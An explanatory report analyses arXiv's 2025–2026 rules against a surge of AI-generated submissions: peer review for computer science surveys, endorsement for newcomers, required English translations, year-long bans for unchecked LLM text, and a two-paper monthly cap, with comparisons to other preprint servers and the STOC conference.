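### Reviews and position papers in computer science

Review articles, or surveys, summarise existing research on a subject, and position papers argue for a view. Since 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has considered them only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, as arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025). Authors have to include proof, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

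arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. In a statement quoted by Techyes (2026), it complained that most were "little more than annotated bibliographies" and had no substantial discussion of open research questions. LLMs make such papers easy to produce, since a summary needs no new result. But only someone who knows the literature can tell whether a summary is any good. Under the new rule a moderator can look for proof of acceptance instead.

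Some news reports made the rule sound broader than it is. 404 Media at first implied that arXiv had stopped taking computer science papers that were still under peer review, perhaps because a "review article" sounds like an article under review. The site corrected this, but its story still describes a "blanket ban" on reviews and position papers. In May 2026 Semafor wrote that arXiv had banned all review papers in computer science. Both descriptions are wrong, because arXiv still takes reviews that have passed peer review. Ordinary research papers in computer science don't need peer review. The rule applies only to computer science, though arXiv said other fields might adopt a similar one if they had the same problem.

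arXiv described the rule as stricter enforcement of an old policy. It had never routinely accepted reviews, but moderators used to let them in if they were of academic interest and came from a known researcher. For those researchers the change is large, since a survey that would once have appeared the next morning now has to wait months for referees.

arXiv gave no figures for AI text in reviews, so the computer scientists Yanai Elazar and Maria Antoniak estimated them in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*. They had an LLM sort papers into reviews (including position papers) and everything else, using only titles and abstracts. They then measured AI text with the detector Pangram and, separately, with the mixture method based on word frequencies.

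| AI share in computer science | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |
| Reviews, word frequencies | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Other papers, word frequencies | 6.2% | 18.9% |

The word-frequency figures include a correction for false positives, which matters more for reviews. Before the correction, the method put the AI share of reviews from 2020–2022 at 13.1%, compared with 1.9% for other papers, apparently because reviews written before ChatGPT existed already sounded a little like it.

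Reviews contained more AI text than other papers, but there are far fewer of them. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that AI-generated papers of other kinds outnumbered AI-generated reviews almost six to one, so even if the rule kept out every AI-generated review, it wouldn't affect about six in seven of the AI-generated papers in computer science. The rule also keeps out reviews that people wrote themselves, and Pangram didn't flag 57% of the reviews from 2025.

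This makes the rule look like a poor way to reduce AI text. But arXiv also complained that the reviews had little substance, which the study didn't measure. If most of them were annotated bibliographies, rejecting them saves moderators' time whether a person or an AI wrote them.

The burden falls very unevenly across subjects. In the study's sample, reviews and position papers made up 49.2% of Computers and Society (cs.CY), which covers subjects such as education and the social effects of technology, but only 2.4% of computer vision. Elazar and Antoniak warn that cs.CY could lose half its papers. This projection assumes that moderators sort papers as the LLM did and that none of the reviews and position papers pass peer review first. Sorting may also be harder in practice than in the study's test. Two researchers agreed well on 200 papers, but they had picked half of them for words like "survey"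 and half for words like "experimental", which probably left out many borderline cases. For example, moderators could disagree on whether an essay that draws on interviews and earlier scholarship to criticise a technology is research or a position paper.

Nobody seems to have published a count of computer science reviews on arXiv before and after the rule. Some reviews that would have gone to arXiv have presumably been posted elsewhere. Stanford's library, for example, invites the university's authors to post theirs in the Stanford Digital Repository, which gives each review a permanent identifier immediately.

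### Endorsement for newcomers

Until January 2026, first-time submitters with an email address from a university or research institute generally didn't need anyone to vouch for them. The address was supposed to show that they belonged to the research community. But universities also give addresses to first-year students, and an LLM had already suggested this route to Ginsparg's son for submitting his theory of the universe.

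Since 21 January, newcomers have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Ralph Wijers, the Amsterdam astronomer who then chaired arXiv's editorial advisory council, said the purpose was to curb the growing number of fraudulent submissions, a large fraction of them AI-generated. In remarks relayed by Library Learning Space, he said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from trying to get started by sending arXiv rubbish. The fraud he describes seems to involve people passing off machine-written papers as their own research more than experienced scientists faking data.

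According to arXiv's help page *Math Endorsement*, mathematicians may get an endorsement automatically, without asking for one, if they have an institutional address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author posted. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), summarising a report in *Nature*, says the general rule requires an institutional address and either a publication record or a recommendation. The mathematics page is less strict. It encourages newcomers to register an institutional address "if they have one", and those without one can still ask someone to endorse them.

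To request an endorsement, a newcomer starts a submission and receives an email to forward to a possible endorser. They can find one by looking up arXiv papers that their own paper cites and clicking a link under each abstract that shows which of its authors can endorse. According to *How do I become an endorser?*, an endorser typically needs two to five papers that arXiv made public between three months and five years ago. The endorser should know the newcomer or see the paper, but doesn't have to check that its results are right. One endorsement is enough for a field, but a physicist who has posted for twenty years may still need one before submitting to computer science for the first time.

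A doctoral student can ask their supervisor to vouch for them, perhaps with one email, but an engineer who works alone or a lecturer at a college where nobody uses arXiv has to write to strangers. arXiv considers it inappropriate to email many of them at once or to keep asking the same person. The strangers have good reason to ignore such requests, because a machine-written paper can look fine on a five-minute read. As AI gets better at imitating research, it becomes harder for honest outsiders to persuade anyone to vouch for them.

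One independent researcher raised the endorsement rule with arXiv and published the exchange in *Open Letter* (2026). By the researcher's account, they disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The letter proposes letting newcomers without an endorser submit provisionally, with arXiv reviewing their papers. That would be fairer to newcomers, but it would return papers from unknown authors, which take the most checking, to the people whose workload the rule was meant to reduce.

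The best evidence that the rule works is Morrisett's remark in May that arXiv seemed to be rejecting fewer papers. The rule can't do much about established authors who use AI to post more, and they account for a good part of the growth in mathematics. A determined cheat may also get past it by buying a place on a paper that someone else submits. The cheat could then claim that paper and, with a university email address, perhaps qualify for automatic endorsement.

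### A full English version

Since 11 February 2026, arXiv has required papers to be in English or include a full English translation. Previously, an English abstract was enough. arXiv announced the change on 21 November 2025 and originally planned it for 1 February, according to Slator, a translation industry news site. arXiv accepts machine translations if they are faithful to the original.

The English requirement has more to do with moderators' time than with AI-written papers. Wijers told Feder (2026), a reporter for *Physics Today*, that moderators can't judge papers in languages they don't read. When he moderated high-energy astrophysics, he spent about 30 seconds on each paper and had at most half an hour a day. arXiv had discussed requiring English for years, and decided to do so because submissions had grown and free translation software was good enough.

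Only about 1% of submissions are in other languages, or around 240 papers a month at the average of 24,000 submissions that Feder gives. But the announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within several weeks, which arXiv's managers called a record. Many came from French mathematicians, who still publish important work in French. For example, a French-language paper on algebraic geometry that arXiv posted in 2005 has more than 1,200 citations. Critics said the policy treated speakers of other languages as second-class participants, and some offered to moderate papers in their own languages.

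Several also suggested that moderators run the translation software themselves. Licia Verde, a cosmologist who chairs arXiv's science advisory council, replied that authors should keep control of how their work appears. This is reasonable because small errors matter in mathematics. The French *positif*, for instance, normally includes zero, while the English "positive" normally doesn't, so a literal translation can change a theorem. The author is the person most likely to notice such an error, but has to spend time looking for it. Wijers himself said that AI translation was "good but not good enough", in a comment to *Nature* relayed by Slashdot.

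Sigurðsson expects the rule to bring in more foreign-language papers, since moderators can now assess them from the translation. Wijers doesn't expect the rule to be permanent, and thinks that in about five years arXiv may be able to translate papers for readers on request. The rule affects only one paper in a hundred, so it could hardly have slowed the surge.

### A year's ban for unchecked AI text

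On 14 May 2026 Dietterich announced the harshest measure in a thread on X. As 404 Media reported, arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked what an LLM had written for them. His examples were invented references and comments that the LLM had addressed to the author. In one comment, the LLM offers to make changes to a 200-word summary. In another, it writes that the data in a table are only illustrative and the author should fill in the real numbers.

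arXiv's test is narrower than the headline on that report, which said it would ban researchers who submit "AI slop". An author could submit a paper written entirely by an LLM without risking a ban, as long as the references exist and no stray comments remain in the text. A physicist who did careful work could still lose access if she asked a chatbot to complete her bibliography and it added references that don't exist. TNW, a technology news site, noted that other kinds of AI-assisted misconduct need peer review and oversight by institutions. Fabricated data, for example, leave no incontrovertible evidence in a paper.

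After the ban, according to Dietterich, authors must get each new paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before arXiv will take it. Ars Technica (2026) called this requirement permanent. But Sigurðsson later told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work only in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. Even so, the restriction may last longer than the ban, especially for mathematicians, who could wait a year for a single referee, whereas a computer scientist might get three papers through conferences in that time.

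arXiv's policy had made authors responsible for LLM errors since 2023. Dietterich said arXiv had "clarified" its penalties, and Sigurðsson also described the change as one of enforcement. But most authors could not have known the penalty beforehand. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, pointed out that Dietterich had announced it on social media and not on a formal arXiv page, though Dietterich had confirmed it in an interview with *Nature*.

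Techyes reports that a moderator must document the evidence and the chair of the subject section must confirm it before the ban takes effect. Authors can appeal.

arXiv generally holds all co-authors responsible. If one of five authors pasted in an invented reference, the other four can lose access too, which gives them a reason to read the bibliography. This applies only to people who agreed to be authors. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that adding someone without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally report to the institution concerned.

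Collaborations with thousands of members are another exception, since suspending every member would shut down much of particle physics. arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted the paper without clearance, though it would watch that person's later submissions closely and might also suspend the person. Members have posted papers without their collaboration's internal checks, and outsiders have listed a whole collaboration as co-authors without telling it.

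### Can arXiv enforce the ban?

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, supports the aim but doubts the ban can work. He told Times Higher Education that, judging by the estimates of Zhao and colleagues, authors will post thousands of manuscripts with invented references every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If arXiv saves work by punishing only a few, authors will have little reason to start checking their references.

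The first half of this objection is strong because the evidence must be "incontrovertible". In the audit of computing education research described earlier, there were about 33 suspicious references to check by hand for each paper found to contain an invented one. The chairs are another bottleneck. If 5,000 cases came up in a year and 3,000 were in computer science, that section's chair would have to confirm about twelve bans every working day.

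The threat of a ban weakens quickly if arXiv pursues only some cases. In a hypothetical example, an author keeps posting papers that each contain an invented reference, and every paper has the same chance of leading to a 365-day ban.

| Chance of a ban per paper | Expected ban per paper | Chance of a ban within 20 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 365 days | 100% |
| 10% | 36.5 days | 88% |
| 1% | 3.7 days | 18% |
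| 0.1% | 9 hours | 2% |

At 1%, the expected cost of posting one such paper is less than four days without arXiv, which someone who posts twice a year would hardly notice. The real incentive is weaker still, because authors who skip the check don't know whether their paper contains an invented reference. If only one unchecked paper in ten does, the expected ban for not checking falls to about nine hours. (The peer-review requirement and the embarrassment add to the cost, but they shrink with the chance of a ban too.)

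The last column is less favourable to Richardson's argument. If each bad paper has a 10% chance of being caught, an occasional offender will usually escape, but someone who posts twenty will very likely be caught. If Dietterich is right that a small proportion of authors cause much of the trouble, patchy enforcement could still exclude many of them, even without persuading everyone else to check their references.

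Anna Abalkina, the research-integrity specialist in Berlin, defends the ban. She told Times Higher Education that science has "a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms". She sees the ban as aimed mainly at paper mills, with an appeals process to protect legitimate authors. Some other academics thought a one-year ban was too harsh for a first offence.

The ban may mostly catch careless authors rather than paper mills, because a business that sells papers can afford software that looks up every reference. A mill can also find new customers when arXiv bans the old ones. The ban may still hurt mills indirectly by making their product less attractive, since everyone who buys a place on the author list risks suspension if the mill does sloppy work.

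How much a ban hurts also depends on how much the author values posting on arXiv. Richardson notes that in computer science and AI, a paper on arXiv can bring status in itself, so a year-long ban hurts researchers in those fields. A person with no research career who wanted to publicise one theory of the universe has much less to lose.

The number of bans does not seem to be public. 澎湃新闻 reports that arXiv banned "a batch" of authors in May over invented references, but this is a Chinese summary of an English article and may only be a loose description of Dietterich's announcement. Without a count, authors can't judge their chances of being caught, and outsiders can't tell which row of the table is closest to reality.

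Natalie Khalil, who founded the AI peer-review company Reviewer3, objects that the papers arXiv turns away will become another platform's problem. She would rather preprint servers checked more papers, using tools that verify references and test whether code runs. Her company sells reviewing software, so she has an interest in that solution. Dietterich answers this kind of objection by saying that arXiv doesn't have to host irresponsible work just because someone else will. That is a fair answer for arXiv's own readers, but it implies that the ban may do little for science as a whole.

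Researchers could measure the ban's effect by repeating the study of invented references and comparing arXiv with bioRxiv before and after May 2026. If invented references fell on arXiv alone, that would suggest that authors had begun to check them, although it wouldn't show that their papers had improved in other ways. The monthly totals are a much cruder measure. 澎湃新闻 reported that arXiv received about 30,000 papers a month from March to July, and by September, with all four rules in force, Boboris was reporting more than 40,000.

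## Limiting each submitter to two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active at once. The rules it introduced between October 2025 and May 2026 set no such limit, so someone with an endorsement and a clean bibliography could post ten papers in a month unless a moderator objected.

### What counts towards the limit

The two-paper limit applies across all of arXiv, so a computer scientist can't submit two papers to cs.AI and another two to cs.LG in the same month. Each paper counts only toward the limit of the person who submits it. If five people wrote it, the other four can still submit two papers each that month. 闻乐 notes that arXiv therefore advises co-authors to agree on who will submit.

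arXiv counts submissions and not announced papers, because moderators spend time on a paper whether or not they accept it.

| What happens to a paper | Does it use one of the submitter's two slots? |
|---|---|
| arXiv announces it | Yes |
| Moderators reject it | Yes |
| The submitter deletes it before announcement | No |
| A co-author submits it | No, it uses the co-author's slot |
| It is still on hold when a new month begins | Not one of the new month's slots |
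| The submitter posts a revised version | No |

An active submission seems to be one that arXiv has neither announced nor declined. The limit of three active submissions mainly affects people whose papers are on hold. If an author submits two papers in October and both are still on hold in mid-November, they don't count towards November's two. But they presumably still take up two of the three active places, so the author can submit only one more paper until a moderator deals with one of them. This can happen in a slow category such as cs.CY, where one paper in ten has taken more than four weeks to appear.

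The allowance renews on the first of the month, so the wait also depends on the date of submission. Someone who submits two papers on 30 November can submit two more the next day, as long as arXiv has announced at least one of the first two by then, while someone who submits two on 1 November has to wait thirty days to submit another.

telescoper wasn't sure whether the cap also applied to revised versions. It doesn't. arXiv limits those separately, to one a week after the fifth version. An author can therefore add a follow-up result to an existing paper without using a slot, which gives people who might have split a study into slices a reason to keep it together.

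There is no exception for conference deadlines, or for authors with a backlog of finished papers. arXiv's advice to both is to plan ahead.

It is less clear how the cap applies to people and organisations that submit for others. According to arXiv's *Submission Guidelines*, authors should normally submit their own papers. arXiv's *third party submission* help page lists exceptions that predate the cap, including some journals, learned societies and the French repository HAL, which passes on papers from its users. Conference software can also deposit a whole set of proceedings automatically. A literal limit of two a month would make these arrangements useless, so arXiv presumably exempts them. Administrative assistants may also submit, although arXiv discourages it. Papers an assistant submits through a professor's account would count towards the professor's limit, but an assistant who submits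 for thirty professors from their own account might reach the limit after two papers.

### The limits before October 2026

arXiv already limited how fast people could submit, but it left the decision to individual moderators, as Gault reported. They stepped in when someone was sending far more papers than one person could plausibly have written. Since 2024 there had also been the limit of three active submissions, which arXiv has kept.

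The 2024 limit did little to slow an author whose papers went through without trouble. arXiv announces papers five nights a week, so someone who submitted three a day and had them all announced the same evening could in theory have posted more than sixty in a month, unless a moderator intervened.

When moderators decided whom to restrict, one who knew the field could let a careful physicist post six related papers at once and still restrict someone who sent six bad ones. But moderators had to notice the pattern, decide how many papers were too many and deal with any complaint. Someone who spread eight papers over four categories might not have stood out to any moderator. Software can enforce a fixed limit without taking up anyone's time, and a submitter can't argue that a moderator singled them out.

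arXiv can still ask a particular author to submit less than the cap allows.

### Why limiting a few people could save a lot of time

Boboris justified the cap by saying that it shares out the moderators' work more fairly and gives arXiv time to improve its tools. The fairness argument is based on Dietterich's statement that a small proportion of authors take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

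Suppose 1,000 people submit papers in a month. Of these, 950 send one paper each, which takes a moderator one minute to check. The other 50 send six papers each, fluent but doubtful, and each paper takes twenty minutes. These 50 people submit 300 of the 1,250 papers, or 24%, but take up 100 of the moderators' 116 hours, or 86%.

If nobody breaks or evades a cap of two, the 50 prolific submitters send 100 papers between them. The total falls by only 16%, to 1,050 papers, but the moderators' time falls by 58%, to 49 hours. This is the best case for the cap, and it depends on prolific submitters sending papers that are hard to assess. If their papers took a minute each, like everyone else's, the cap would save only 16% of the time, and much of that saving would come from keeping out or delaying good work.

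arXiv's moderators can see which of these is closer to the truth, but arXiv has not published the share of papers, rejections or holds that come from people who send more than two a month.

The second reason, buying time, applies even if the cap would be a poor permanent rule. While a repository tests new filters, it may reasonably prefer a crude limit for a few months to a growing backlog of held papers, but this reason weakens if the limit stays in place much longer.

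### Four cases

Avasthi's critique mentions a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work. If the head of the laboratory usually submits everything, the third paper has to wait until the next month. But a co-author can submit it the same day if they have an account and an endorsement in the right field. Most laboratories would therefore only have to send an email and perhaps go to some trouble to get a student endorsed.

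A mathematician who wrote all three papers alone has no co-author to submit the third. They must wait between a day and a month to submit it, depending on when they submitted the first two. The delay may not matter after two years of work, unless a rival posts the same theorem in the meantime.

Applying the cap to each submitter makes it much tighter for people who work alone. Five people who write all their papers together can post ten a month, and a collaboration with hundreds of members has more slots than it could use. telescoper expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns submitting, which seems consistent with arXiv's own advice to co-authors.

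A doctoral student wants to post five thesis chapters as separate papers before applying for jobs. Submitting alone, the student can post two in June, two in July and the last on 1 August, which takes 32 days if the first goes up on 30 June and two months if it goes up on 1 June. If the supervisor is a co-author and has two submissions left that month, four chapters can go up in the first month and the fifth in the second. A friend who had no part in the work shouldn't submit any of them, since arXiv expects submitters to be authors.

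If three of the chapters use the same data to answer almost the same question, the student could also combine them, which is presumably what arXiv wants the cap to encourage. If the five chapters cover different topics, combining them would only make them harder to find.

If an author submits a paper on 3 October and a moderator declines it on the 8th, the paper still counts towards the limit and the author has one slot left. Using that slot to resubmit a corrected version leaves none for a second paper until November, and another rejection would leave the author with no October papers on arXiv. The author could appeal instead, though *Appealing a moderation decision* warns that this can take some time. If the appeal succeeds, arXiv posts the paper that used the first slot, so the author has lost only time.

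Most people will rarely lose a slot to a rejection. If moderators reject about 6% of papers, the rough average calculated earlier, someone who submits two every month for a year will lose one or two of their 24 slots. An author with a 40% rejection rate will lose nine or ten.

An author could also get a slot back by deleting a paper while it is on hold, before the moderator decides. The moderator may already have spent twenty minutes on it, so the number of slots used doesn't quite measure the moderators' work. Someone sending doubtful papers could repeatedly delete whatever arXiv holds and try another, but this would work badly in the long term because arXiv looks more closely at people whose papers it has delayed before and can restrict them individually.

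A paper mill could get around the limit by rotating submitters. To post 30 papers a month, it would need 15 submitters, and it could use its customers, since they are the papers' listed authors. If it sold four authorships on each paper, all to different people, it would have 120 possible submitters, who could submit 240 papers a month between them.

Customers who are new to arXiv need endorsements, and finding fifteen endorsed people is harder than finding one. Rotation also exposes the mill's customers to the penalties for unchecked AI text. CERN Courier reported that arXiv typically holds co-authors jointly responsible, so all four customers could lose their access over one paper with invented references. The cap makes business harder for mills, but it won't stop a reasonably well-organised one.

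The cap is much more effective against one person who generates twenty papers a month with an LLM and has no co-authors, because it cuts that person's submissions to two. People working alone account for some of the recent growth in mathematics submissions. But their papers aren't necessarily bad, and the cap will also slow down a mathematician who works alone and uses AI well.

### Whether everyone should pay for a few

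Avasthi mainly objects that arXiv restricted every submitter over a problem it blamed on a small group. The same limit now applies even in categories that grew far less than cs.AI.

The cap will rarely affect most authors. The best available figures are for mathematics, where 0.49% of active authors posted ten or more papers between January and August 2026. Averaging more than two a month over that period would have taken at least 17 papers, so fewer than one author in 200 posted faster than the cap allows, and co-authors could have submitted some of those papers. More people will exceed two in a single busy month, and the figures leave out rejected papers. Still, 24 papers a year is generous for anyone who isn't submitting on behalf of a large group.

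This answers part of the complaint but also raises the question of whether the cap is useful. If hardly anyone submits more than two papers a month, a limit of two can't hold back many papers. The cap would then help moderators only if the few people above it cause a great deal of work, as Dietterich says they do.

Limiting only cs.AI would have been a poor alternative because authors choose their own category. Some would have submitted their extra papers to neighbouring categories, and moderators would have had to move them to cs.AI.

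Avasthi's point about track records is stronger. Under the cap, a researcher with a hundred accepted papers gets the same two slots as someone whose last five were rejected. arXiv can already tell the two apart, and its moderators already scrutinise established authors less. Using track records to set the limit would have the drawback of favouring people who are already well known. But the main argument for treating everyone alike is that it is simple and quick to introduce, which matters less the longer the cap stays in place.

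### Rejections and self-censorship

Counting rejected papers toward the cap gives authors a reason not to send work that a moderator might turn down. Avasthi thinks they will censor themselves. arXiv seems to want some of this, since it hopes the cap will encourage people to send their strongest work.

The papers most likely to be rejected aren't always the worst. Suppose an author has two routine papers, each with a 2% chance of rejection, and an unusual one that falls between two fields and has a 30% chance. With only two submissions a month, the author will probably send the routine papers and keep the unusual one for later, even if it is the most interesting of the three. Before October, submitting it too would have taken little more than the time to upload it.

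The cap gives authors almost no incentive to hold papers back unless they have more papers than slots. Someone with only one paper ready can submit it and, even if a rejection uses up the slot, be no worse off than before the cap, because they had no other use for the slot.

arXiv also has a good reason for counting rejections. If it returned the slot each time, a person sending nothing but bad papers could keep going indefinitely, and the people who take the most moderating would be the only ones with no limit. A compromise would be to return the slot when a moderator declines a paper because arXiv doesn't cover its subject, since that says nothing about the quality of the work. But authors would then have something new to argue about, and each argument would probably produce another support ticket.

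### No stated end

arXiv calls the cap a stopgap but hasn't said what would end it. Avasthi points out that the announcement offers only a promise to monitor and adjust. Researchers therefore bear the cost of tools that arXiv hasn't built yet, with no way to tell how close it is to finishing them.

It would be hard for arXiv to name a date for lifting the cap, because it doesn't know how quickly AI tools will improve or whether its own filters will work. It could still promise to relax the cap under stated conditions, such as raising the limit to four once nine in ten held papers get a decision within a week, or once support tickets fall from 22 per hundred submissions to the 2023 level of about 14. Setting a date to review the cap would be easier still. Without any of these commitments, the temporary cap could last for years without anyone deciding that it should, if submissions keep growing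 and it keeps looking necessary.

### Is slower publication a loss?

Avasthi also objects to the idea behind the cap, which is to tie submissions to the number of volunteer moderators. Scientists who use AI agents and automated laboratories can now get from one question to the next in days, so under such a limit the public record will fall further behind the research every month. The fastest scientists will reach the limit first, and Avasthi thinks they are often the people open science most wants to include.

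Cutts is more sympathetic to slowing down, arguing that publishing more papers isn't the same as making progress. Cutts compares the cap with Slowly, a penpal app that takes longer to deliver messages the further apart the users live. Because Cutts couldn't follow up quickly, Cutts thought harder about each letter and tried to say something worth the wait, and the number of letters stayed manageable. Even so, Cutts sees the cap as something of a last resort for arXiv.

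The comparison works better for how many letters people send than for how fast they arrive. Slowly delays every message, whereas arXiv still announces most papers within one working day. A researcher who writes four papers a year won't notice the limit, so it gives them no new reason to take more care. Only people who would otherwise submit three or more papers in a month have to choose which ones to submit.

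For those people, the two arguments lead to different predictions. If Cutts is right, a researcher with six small results will think about which matter and put them into two better papers, and readers will lose only some repetition. If Avasthi is right, the researcher will post two and leave the other four unpublished, so nobody else can use them. Both will probably happen. Authors with several results from one project can usually combine them, and arXiv's exemption for revised versions makes this easier. A negative result unrelated to the author's other work is more likely to go unpublished, because it wouldn't fit in another paper.

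### The first month

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, as Times Higher Education reported, compared with 40,363 in September. The article described this as a continued rise "despite" the cap, which is accurate, but it isn't good evidence that the cap failed.

Monthly submissions rose 4.4%, but submissions per calendar day rose only 1.1%. The daily figure understates the rise because October's extra day was a Saturday, and researchers submit most of their papers on weekdays. Both months had 22 weekdays and one American public holiday, so the average per weekday also rose 4.4%, from 1,835 to 1,916.

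This is close to what one would expect if the cap had made no difference. Submissions grew by about 55% in the year to September, or 3.7% a month. Another month at that rate would have brought about 41,900. arXiv announced the cap on the day it took effect, so authors couldn't have inflated September's figure by rushing to submit before it.

But the match could be a coincidence, because submissions vary with the season. If October would normally have been 10% higher than September, for instance, arXiv would have received about 44,400 papers without the cap, over 2,000 more than it actually did. Comparing the 4.4% with the change between the same two months in earlier years would help account for the season, though it would still rely on a single October under the cap.

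Even a clear rise wouldn't prove that the cap was useless. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 submitters, co-authors might submit half of the papers that the 50 prolific people can no longer send, and 10% more people might submit the following month, in the same proportions.

| Hypothetical month | Papers | Moderators' time |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1,250 | 116 hours |
| Cap, with no papers passed to co-authors | 1,050 | 49 hours |
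| Cap, with co-authors submitting half of the excess | 1,150 | 83 hours |
| The same, with 10% more submitters | 1,265 | 91 hours |

In the last row, arXiv receives more papers than it did before the cap, but its moderators spend 22% less time on them. A cap on each submitter can't limit the total while the number of submitters keeps growing, but it may still reduce the moderators' work.

The count on arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page is also a weak measure of the cap's effect because it seems to leave out rejected papers. If the cap mostly stopped people from sending papers that moderators would have rejected, the published total would hardly change. It could even rise if authors responded by sending better papers and moderators accepted more of them.

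According to Times Higher Education, "prolific" authors say there are explanations for their output. One person may upload everything that a large group writes, or may have finished several long projects in the same month. An author can appear on ten new papers in a month without breaking the rule if co-authors submit eight of them. A high count is a reason to look at the papers, but it doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with them.

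### Better ways to tell whether it works

The most direct measure would be the number of submissions per submitter before and after 1 October. arXiv could publish how many people sent three or more papers in September, how many papers they sent in total, and how often moderators rejected them. Outsiders can work out part of this from each paper's public page, which names the submitter, but rejected papers have no public page.

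They should also count papers per author. If a group posted twelve papers in September through one submitter and twelve in October through six, it complied with the cap without slowing down, but a count by submitter would make the cap look successful. A jump in submissions on the first day of each month would suggest that authors were waiting for new slots and that the cap was delaying papers more than preventing them.

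Comparing the same people's submissions before and after the cap can overstate its effect. Someone who sent eight papers in September was probably having an unusually busy month and would have sent fewer in October anyway. To allow for this, one could measure how far submissions fell in October 2025, when there was no cap, among people who had sent three or more papers that September. Only a larger fall in 2026 would suggest that the cap had an effect.

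A lower rejection rate might mean that authors were choosing their papers better, or that they were deleting held papers to save a slot, so arXiv would also have to count deletions.

Waiting times are the measure closest to the cap's purpose, since Dietterich's complaint was that good papers were being delayed. The wait for the slowest tenth of papers and the number still on hold at the end of each month would be more informative than the median wait, which was already one working day in most categories. If both fall while submissions keep breaking records, the cap will have achieved much of its purpose.

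## Other ways to ration reviewers' attention

A server can run out of moderators' time with far fewer papers than arXiv receives. engrXiv (2025), a preprint server for engineering, posted nearly 1,200 papers in 2025, up from about 640 in 2024. Its 2025 total is less than arXiv now receives on an average weekday. Its team attributed the rise to better visibility and a surge of AI-generated spam that, from about mid-2025, was coherent enough to pass a casual glance.

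engrXiv's moderators ended up declining roughly half of what people sent. If that was the rate for the whole year, they received about 2,400 papers. Even if they had already declined a quarter in 2024, they would have received only about 850 that year, so the number of papers to check nearly tripled. This is what happens when a server keeps its rules and simply rejects more. It stays open to everyone, but the volunteers do all the extra work.

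### Closing a server or narrowing its subject

The Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit, runs OSF Preprints, a platform that hosts 14 servers managed by research communities. The Center's own staff moderated a general server for all other papers. On 25 August 2025, the Center stopped accepting new papers on the general server while it reviewed the server's future. It made the suspension indefinite on 16 October, according to its *Update on the Future of OSF Preprints* (2025), and a year later Cutts still described the server as paused. The community servers have stayed open. Papers already on the general server remain available, and their authors can revise them.

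AI was only part of the reason for the suspension. The Center for Open Science's *Suspension of Submissions to Generalist Preprint Server for Review and Next Steps* (2025) mentions a growing number of suspicious or poor papers, and suggests that the server's broad rules attracted them. Moderating the server also required experts in every field, which the Center didn't have. After the review, the Center concluded that many of the papers belonged on specialised servers.

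Closing a server eliminates nearly all of its moderators' work, but authors may submit their papers to other servers and add to the work of the moderators there. Closing a general server is hardest on researchers whose field has no server of its own, since it was meant for them.

SocArXiv, one of the community servers, narrowed its scope instead. In 2025 it kept social science but stopped taking humanities papers, because much of the junk was in religion, philosophy and language studies and it had no moderators trained in those fields. It now sends humanities authors to Knowledge Commons, a humanities archive that agreed to the arrangement. It also began requiring submitters to have an ORCID, a free identifier for researchers, but anyone can register for one, so this only adds a step for scammers.

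In November 2025 SocArXiv also paused submissions of papers that tested AI models, proposed new ones or theorised about the future of AI. Moderators could then reject such papers by topic, without judging their quality. The pause exempted peer-reviewed work and, case by case, empirical research on AI in society. A study of how a chatbot ranks job applicants could be either rejected or exempted, since it tests an AI model but also concerns discrimination in hiring.

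A ban on one topic doesn't stop AI-generated papers on others, such as migration or voting. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written* showed that arXiv's rule on computer science reviews has the same weakness.

SocArXiv accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. In the 30 days to 16 February 2026, when the narrower scope and the pause were both new, it accepted 355, a pace of about 4,300 a year. The restrictions didn't stop its growth. They may still have saved time, but SocArXiv has no figures for total submissions, so nobody knows how many papers its moderators rejected, though it reported a much higher rejection rate than before.

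The pause lasted about three months, but the policy that followed it still excludes technical papers on AI unless they have passed peer review or the author wins an appeal. SocArXiv's *AI Policy* (2026) is also stricter than arXiv's about generated text. Authors may use LLMs for translation, copy-editing and data analysis if they disclose it, but they may not use generated paragraphs verbatim. Moderators look for warning signs such as "fanciful equations", grand new frameworks and papers divided into many short sections. They can put a doubtful paper on hold and move on to papers that look more human-written.

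SocArXiv acknowledges in its policy that LLMs will probably learn the rules from their training data and help people write papers that technically comply. Its director, Cohen (2026), accepts that moderators' decisions won't be perfectly consistent and refuses to enter a technological arms race. This approach leaves moderators free to reject a paper that satisfies every written rule but is obviously empty. It also makes it harder for an honest newcomer to know what will pass.

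### Making authors explain their work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. Submissions had already risen by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and had tripled to 60,000 at ICLR.

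The committee was worried about more than the number of papers. AI tools now let people make progress on important open problems without understanding them, and a conference gains little from a speaker who can't answer basic questions about their own theorem. For 2027 it therefore introduced several rules as an experiment:

- Nobody can be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, and the organisers publish every submission.
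- Each submission needs a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may both use LLMs, but have to disclose how.

Unlike arXiv's cap, STOC's limit applies to every author, so co-authors gain nothing by taking turns to submit. But a professor who has worked on six papers, each with a different student, has to drop one or take their name off it.

Publishing the submissions discourages people from sending unfinished drafts, and lets reviewers give a paper to an LLM without breaking confidentiality. In its original call for papers, STOC wanted authors to post their submissions on arXiv before the 2 November deadline. Under arXiv's cap, someone starting in October with five papers of their own could have submitted only four to arXiv by then. Under the final policy, the organisers post the papers themselves.

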